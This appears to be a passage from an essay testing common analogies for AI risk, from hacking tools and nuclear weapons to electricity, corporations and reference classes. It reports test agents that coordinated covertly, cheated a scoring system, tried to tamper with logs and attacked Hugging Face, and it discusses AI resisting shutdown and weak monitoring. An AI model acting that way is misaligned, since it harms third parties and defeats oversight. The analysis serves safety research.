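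Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that it will easily turn into influence. Their doubts are consistent with Velez and colleagues' results. But a one-point shift would be very hard to detect in an election result, so the absence of visible effects is only weak evidence against it.

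The severity premise is false for typed conversations, since AI changes more minds per conversation than the best human persuaders tested. The frequency premise is the most uncertain. A chatbot can hold millions of conversations in the hour a canvasser needs for a few, but nobody knows how many people will choose to discuss politics with a chatbot, or how often a second conversation would restore an effect that has faded.

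### AI and earlier hacking tools

Programmers and criminals were using software to look for security flaws long before chatbots existed. One method, called fuzzing, feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input until it crashes. Other tools, such as the free program Metasploit, help people test whether a system can withstand an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues compared AI with existing hacking tools in 2024 and concluded that downloadable models added little risk when used to search for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used such models to do this. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair flaws first, and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and would invest in using them, and that improvements in AI would not drastically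 change the balance between attack and defence.

Newer models put that last assumption in doubt because they do more of the work. A fuzzer can report that a program crashes, but usually somebody still has to work out why and whether an attacker could exploit it. Suppose a fuzzer finds 100 promising flaws a week and a criminal group's experts can turn five of them into working attacks. If the fuzzer found 1,000 flaws instead, the group would still have only five working attacks. If AI can also do the experts' work, the number of attacks is no longer limited by how many flaws the experts can handle.

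In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Fuzzers, which automatically test software for bugs, do not plan or carry out attacks in this way.

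Anthropic's results are consistent with this. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, its Mythos 5 model scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview must also have been well ahead of Opus 4.8, so the jump in ability was not unique to the newest model.

A sceptic can reply that these are the developers' own tests, and that finding a flaw does no harm if the software's owner repairs it in time. Defenders can also use the new models. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and uses the model's abilities in a security product for its business customers. These measures are an attempt to keep Kapoor and colleagues' first assumption true. They give defenders a head start, but only until attackers obtain a comparable model, and they don't help a small firm that never installs updates. Whether AI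 has made software less safe overall therefore depends on how quickly people repair the flaws it finds, and tests of a model's skill don't measure that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Even a very powerful hacking tool normally works on the targets its user chooses. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, could exploit software flaws. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where people share AI models, which OpenAI had not chosen as a target.

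Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how AI agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026; METR, 2026) describes what they found. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents supposed to be working separately communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. The agents used the message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

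The comparison with hacking tools fails here on its premise about safeguards. Much of what limits the harm from an ordinary hacking tool depends on its user, who has to want the attack, choose the victim and risk prison. A seller can refuse suspicious customers, and the police can look for people with a motive. In this case the user was OpenAI, which had no wish to attack Hugging Face, so checking the user's intentions would not have prevented the attack.

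Some older programs have also reached victims that nobody selected. In 1988 the Morris worm copied itself from computer to computer and disabled far more of them than its author intended. But the worm followed fixed instructions for spreading, which engineers could read to predict what it would do next. The OpenAI agents worked out a new plan during the test and shared it with one another.

One incident is not enough to estimate how often this will happen. That would require a count of similar agents and the hours they worked. These agents were taking a hacking test, so they had the tools and a reason to look for flaws. Agents doing someone's accounts might never behave this way. The investigation was also short and took place under conditions set by OpenAI. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent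 investigation of agents behavior*, a post about the findings, argued that investigators should get the kind of access the NTSB has.

The incident is nonetheless strong evidence against assuming that agents will stick to the task they are given. One agent called the activity malicious and took no part, but others continued the attack for days. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot".

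A closer comparison might be with a contractor hired to test a company's security. The contract limits which systems the contractor may attack, and a contractor who breaks into another firm can be sued or sent to prison. The threat of a lawsuit or prison doesn't deter an AI agent in the same way, and few companies have ever employed 1,200 contractors on one test. Anyone running such agents has to build the limits into the computers and networks the agents use, and check that those limits hold when the agents try to get around them.

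## Comparing AI to nuclear weapons, electricity and past scares

The choice of comparison can shape policy, since a government that thinks of AI as a weapon will try to restrict it, while one that thinks of it as electricity will try to spread it. Researchers can test a chatbot against a search engine, but they can't run a trial of advanced AI as a whole against nuclear weapons or electricity. Most of the harm people argue about lies in the future, so there is no record of how these comparisons turned out, but researchers can still check what each one assumes.

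### Nuclear weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make one of the fullest cases for treating AI like a nuclear weapon. They accept that AI resembles electricity in having many uses, but think that comparison leaves out the danger to national security. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of it could develop weapons no rival could resist, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop a state from building it, by hacking that state's data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them.

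Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that kept the superpowers from attacking each other in the Cold War. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced computer chips the way they track enriched uranium.

The claim that AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons is hard to check. After August 1945, people knew what one atomic bomb does to a city. No AI system has done comparable harm, so the claim rests on arguments about future systems. Some of these arguments are serious. A contagious pathogen multiplies, so an AI that helped someone make one could contribute to more deaths than a single bomb. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that people would very probably lose control if they let AI systems improve themselves at full speed, and nobody can check that judgement against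 past attempts.

They contrast this risk with one that physicists could calculate. Before the first bomb test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm, then acknowledge large differences in how people could control the two technologies. Hatz argues that some uses of the comparison don't need a close likeness. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union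 saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. A diplomat can reasonably conclude from this that rivals will probably reject an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead, but the episode is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The likeness is much weaker for control than for stakes:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI chips | Trained AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government can restrict | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, which few companies can make | Computer files |
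| Whether inspectors can count it | Yes, though states can hide some | Partly, but chips emit no radiation | No, once somebody has released the files |
| What a thief gets | The stolen material, which the owner loses | The stolen chips, which the owner loses | A full copy, while the owner keeps the original |
| How fast it has spread | To nine countries in about 80 years | Through worldwide trade, with some export controls | To rivals within months |

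Arms control has relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured the neutrons given off by warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining whether an AI model is dangerous.

Copying also changes the arithmetic of theft. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance per year of losing a copy of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one copy gets out within three years is:

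1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

Someone who steals a warhead has one warhead, but someone who steals a model can give it to everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that chips are physical objects and that the computing power used to build a model closely predicts how well it performs. They propose chips that report their location and shut down if smugglers move them. This could slow a group that wanted to train its own model, but it would do less to stop a group with a stolen copy, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such restrictions gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best ones.

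Nuclear deterrence may not work for AI either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the proposed standoff as a hyperactive version of mutual assured destruction, with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate for an attack that everybody would see, whereas in the AI version a government would act against a research project before it succeeded. The government would therefore have to judge from intelligence reports whether a data centre was running a chatbot or building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to reduce this uncertainty.

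Strategists also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AI matches human abilities. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rapid development leads companies to cut corners.

Most of these differences are reasons to worry more about AI, though critics of the nuclear comparison sometimes treat them as reasons to worry less. If AI could do as much damage as nuclear weapons, it would be more dangerous than they are because it is easier to copy and harder to count. The comparison may well exaggerate the danger because AI turns out to be less destructive, but the fact that AI is software does not show that it will be.

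Some critics prefer to compare accidents with civilian AI to accidents with nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe reactors, because most of the harm from a reactor accident falls on the country that has it. This is a fair reason to expect governments to care about AI accidents at home. It applies less well to software on the internet, which can harm others far away, as happened when one company's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

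### Electricity and other general technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, computers and the internet. They call AI "normal" in the sense that these were, so they expect it to change society greatly, but over decades. Researchers invent a method, then companies build products with it, and then people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

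They see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using AI that generates text or images, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The comparison also supports an argument about safety. If harm comes from using AI rather than inventing it, and use spreads slowly, then companies, courts and regulators have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. They think organisations generally adopt technology this way, giving a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less.

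*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The reply argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project also thinks the most important early users are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and can use each model to help build the next.

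Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures reveal little about what people use AI for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but many of the uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that measured AI use depends heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

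Later evidence has not settled the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the data "cut both ways". People took up chatbots extremely quickly, but with no visible effect on the whole economy. The lack of an effect could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or it could be the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms gain little while they reorganise and a great deal afterwards.

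Suppose people use AI for 2% of working hours today. If that share grows by a fifth each year, it will reach 5% in five years. If it doubles each year, it will reach 64%. An economist who knew only today's share could not choose between the two forecasts, though a few years of consistent measurements would help.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes the related objection that a gradual start doesn't put AI in the same class as earlier technologies. "Slow" is also relative. *Lab vs. Life* observes that before ChatGPT, most people would have thought AI transforming the world within decades was quite fast.

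The speed of ordinary adoption matters much less for dangerous uses. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026 that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may need years to redesign its work around AI, but a criminal can start trying to break into its computers on the day a model comes out. Slow adoption can therefore protect against accidents at work without protecting against deliberate attacks.

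They rely on what they call resilience to counter attacks: repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping schools, hospitals and power companies defend themselves. They point out that defenders came to make good use of fuzzers, which find software bugs automatically. They also admit that, for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

This is a plausible account of how society could cope, but Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's work on resilience so far as "underwhelming". The safeguards premise holds only if the protections exist by the time the danger arrives. Electricity became much safer after people introduced fuses, insulation and wiring codes, but a house without them could still burn down.

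In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, and predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment, AI increased charitable gifts by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's interests, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction, but it makes the idea that people are near the limit look much weaker.

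Comparing AI to electricity helps explain why a new tool may take years to change an office or a factory. It is a poor guide to the worst that AI could do, because AI could look for ways around its safeguards and electricity cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would escape limits set by the outside world, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody builds it.

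### Past scares

Another common argument is that people have feared every important new technology and the world has not ended. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), listing electric light, cars, radio and the internet among the inventions that caused moral panics. He accepted that new technologies have often done harm and that a panic can contain a real concern, but he argued that alarm is so common that it is weak evidence of danger.

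If people raise alarms about nearly every technology, an alarm is only weak evidence that a technology is dangerous. For the same reason, we can't infer much about a particular alarm from the fact that most others were false, unless the technologies have something relevant in common.

Makrehchi (2025) makes a more careful comparison in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, which lists seven upheavals, including the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and argues that people eventually brought each under new rules and institutions. Makrehchi expects AI to be mostly governable too, with a small chance of extreme outcomes.

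His list also includes the Black Death, which killed roughly half of Europe's population, and the contact between Europe and the Americas after 1492, which brought diseases that killed most of the people already living in the Americas. Societies did eventually adapt, but the acceptance premise requires more than some people surviving and making new rules.

The result also depends on which past cases go into the class. Suppose somebody wants to estimate the chance that a feared technology will wipe out humanity. The numbers of cases below are invented, but any real list would also contain no extinctions:

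| Past cases counted | Number | Extinctions | Highest rate consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every technology that caused public alarm | 100 | 0 | 3% |
| Technologies that could plausibly kill millions | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Technologies whose own developers warned of human extinction | 5 | 0 | 45% |

The largest class is the most reassuring, but it consists mainly of things like radio and bicycles, which could never have killed everyone. Leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned that AI could kill everyone, so the smallest class is a closer match. But its five cases are too few to show whether the risk is high or low.

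Another problem is that nobody would be alive to record an extinction. Suppose many civilisations each invent ten technologies that could kill everyone. If each technology has a 1% chance of doing so, 90% of the civilisations survive all ten. If each has a 20% chance, only 11% survive. The survivors in both groups have a history with no extinctions, so they can't tell from it which risk they faced.

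In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it creates no such bias. If Thomas is right, surviving ten such technologies is still evidence for the lower risk, since survival is about eight times as likely if each technology carries a 1% risk as it is if each carries a 20% risk.

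Even without settling that dispute, people can make progress by studying disasters that leave survivors. They can count accidents that killed thousands, as well as near misses. The Cuban Missile Crisis belongs in a record of nuclear danger even though it ended without a nuclear war.

Some warnings about technology were also right. Doctors warned in the 1920s that adding lead to petrol would poison the public, and it did, for decades. In other cases, people acted on the warning and prevented the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. Scientists at NASA and elsewhere later calculated that, without controls, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. It is a mistake to count the ozone warning as a false alarm, because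 the controls prevented that loss.

Crediting prevention whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen would be just as wrong. Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Better crops prevented some famines, but he also badly underestimated how much food farmers could grow. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to fix computers that might misread the new year's date. They repaired real faults, but countries that did much less also had few serious failures.

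Reassurances also have a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark and soon worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could produce it. A fair survey of old predictions would have to include confident dismissals and record what people did after each warning.

### A more capable species

People who fear losing control of AI often compare it to a new species. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. If humans build machines more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the gorillas' position. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Hinton's observation that less intelligent things have rarely controlled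 more intelligent ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. They also think the comparison attributes human power to intelligence when it comes from technology. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge let them change the climate. On this view, AI is one more tool that makes people powerful.

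The AI Futures Project answers that a vague scale can still be useful. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and that difference helps predict what each could do. This is a good answer to the objection about ranking, but it doesn't show that AI will be as far above people as Mozart was above a tree shrew, or that an AI with that much ability would have the power to act on it.

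The comparison with gorillas also depends on AI systems having goals that conflict with ours. Evolution shaped animals to survive and reproduce, so two species that need the same land will often compete for it. Companies train AI systems to do tasks, and a system could be brilliant at chemistry without wanting territory or offspring. Russell and others reply that an AI doesn't need animal instincts to come into conflict with people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. How strongly real systems would seek resources or resist being switched off depends on how companies train them, so we can't infer it from gorillas.

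The comparison is weakest on control because it leaves out real safeguards that AI developers have. Gorillas did not build humans, and they could not test early humans in a laboratory, read their thoughts, retrain the aggressive ones or delete them. AI developers can do imperfect versions of all these things. Russell's comparison raises the question of whether these safeguards would still work on a system much more capable than its developers, but it cannot answer it.

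### A corporation

Others compare AI to corporations, which people have already built and partly learned to control. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a 2017 lecture. A large company can do things that no individual could, such as design an airliner, and it pursues profit even when many of its employees dislike the results. Stross meant the comparison as a warning, but an optimist can use it to argue that people have lived with superhuman organisations for centuries and control them with laws, taxes and courts.

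Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, come close to this view. They think lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They propose treating some advanced systems as actors in society alongside people, states and businesses, with checks and balances among the four. They stress that this describes what the systems do and doesn't require AI to be conscious or to count as a person.

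Much of what restrains a corporation, however, is that it consists of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or call the police, and directors can go to prison. Suppose a company needs 100 employees to carry out a fraud, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%

Now suppose that 100 copies of one AI model do the same work. If they all respond in the same way, they act as one employee, and the chance that none reports the fraud is 98%. Real copies would not behave identically, because they see different information and their answers vary. Even so, the laws that govern companies work better because employees' consciences differ, and a company run by AI might lack that diversity.

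Corporations act more slowly than AI systems because they depend on meetings and contracts, which gives regulators some chance to keep up. But an AI developer can record everything its systems do and rerun the same situation a thousand times, while a regulator can't do this with a board of directors. The comparison between AI and corporations is most useful as a list of controls to check one at a time, since each may work better or worse on AI.

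### The dispute over reference classes

All these comparisons depend on deciding which past cases resemble advanced AI. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson preferred to start from earlier changes of a similar size. In his account, economic growth has sped up dramatically at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. The economy doubled roughly every thousand years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years. If AI caused another change on the same scale, the economy might double within weeks or months. But the earlier changes spread across many people and places, so Hanson did not expect one AI project to leave everyone else behind.

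Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are a good guide when the new case closely resembles them. Students predicting when they will finish an essay, for example, should look at how late they finished the last few. But he argued that a mind able to redesign itself would work differently from anything in the record, so people had to reason about how it would work, however uncertain that was. Hanson replied that a theory invented for one unprecedented event is easy to get wrong, and that people should use theories that have already passed tests on familiar cases.

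Hanson's method limits speculation, but it provides no rule for choosing a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor also start from economic history, but they forecast far slower change because they compare AI to electricity and computers instead of farming and industry. Yudkowsky's method can account for what is new about AI, but it offers few chances to discover a mistake before the predicted event.

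These comparisons mislead partly because people use one name for several methods. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that forecasters were using "outside view" for calculating a rate from past cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts, drawing a loose analogy and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Good evidence supports some of these methods, such as the reference class forecasts that planners make for roads. Somebody who says "the outside view is that AI will be fine" may be presenting a hunch as if that evidence supported it. Kokotajlo proposed that forecasters stop using the phrase and name the method instead.

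Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that AI risk has no useful reference class, and so rejects attempts to put a probability on catastrophe, but it uses past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread. These positions are consistent if history is informative about adoption but not about catastrophe, since many technologies have been adopted and none has caused a comparable catastrophe. But then the history of adoption can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely either.

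Matthew Barnett goes further in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea, but thinks people too often use them as arguments, which gives the impression of a detailed model of AI where none exists. An opponent can usually find an analogy that supports the opposite conclusion. If one person compares training an AI to raising a tiger cub, another can compare it to breeding sheepdogs, and neither comparison explains how training affects a model.

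Matthijs Maas (2023) collected 55 metaphors for AI in the review *AI is like...*. Maas argues that these metaphors matter even when they are poor evidence, because they influence which laws people think of applying. For example, calling AI a product suggests safety standards, and calling it a weapon suggests a treaty.

Barnett's criticism is fair for comparisons that only point out a likeness. A comparison can be more useful if it leads to a question that people can investigate directly. The comparison to corporations suggests testing whether copies of a model will report one another's misconduct, and the comparison to nuclear weapons suggests measuring how long rivals take to match a new model. The argument could then rest on evidence about AI instead of on the comparison.

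### Safe because it is weak

AI systems have a short record of their own, which might seem a better guide than any comparison. In a 2026 report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026.

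METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to how the company had trained the models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic also showed METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

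How long a good safety record lasts depends on the reason for it. Suppose AI systems do a billion tasks a year and try something seriously harmful in one task out of a million, or 1,000 times a year. If each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, there will be a disaster about once a century. If more capable systems succeed one time in 100, there will be about ten disasters a year, even though they attempt harm no more often.

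Twenty years without a disaster would be normal for the weaker model and would be no evidence about the stronger one. A record that resulted from good safeguards would be more reassuring if they also worked on the new model. To use such a record, a developer would have to count attempts as well as disasters. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.
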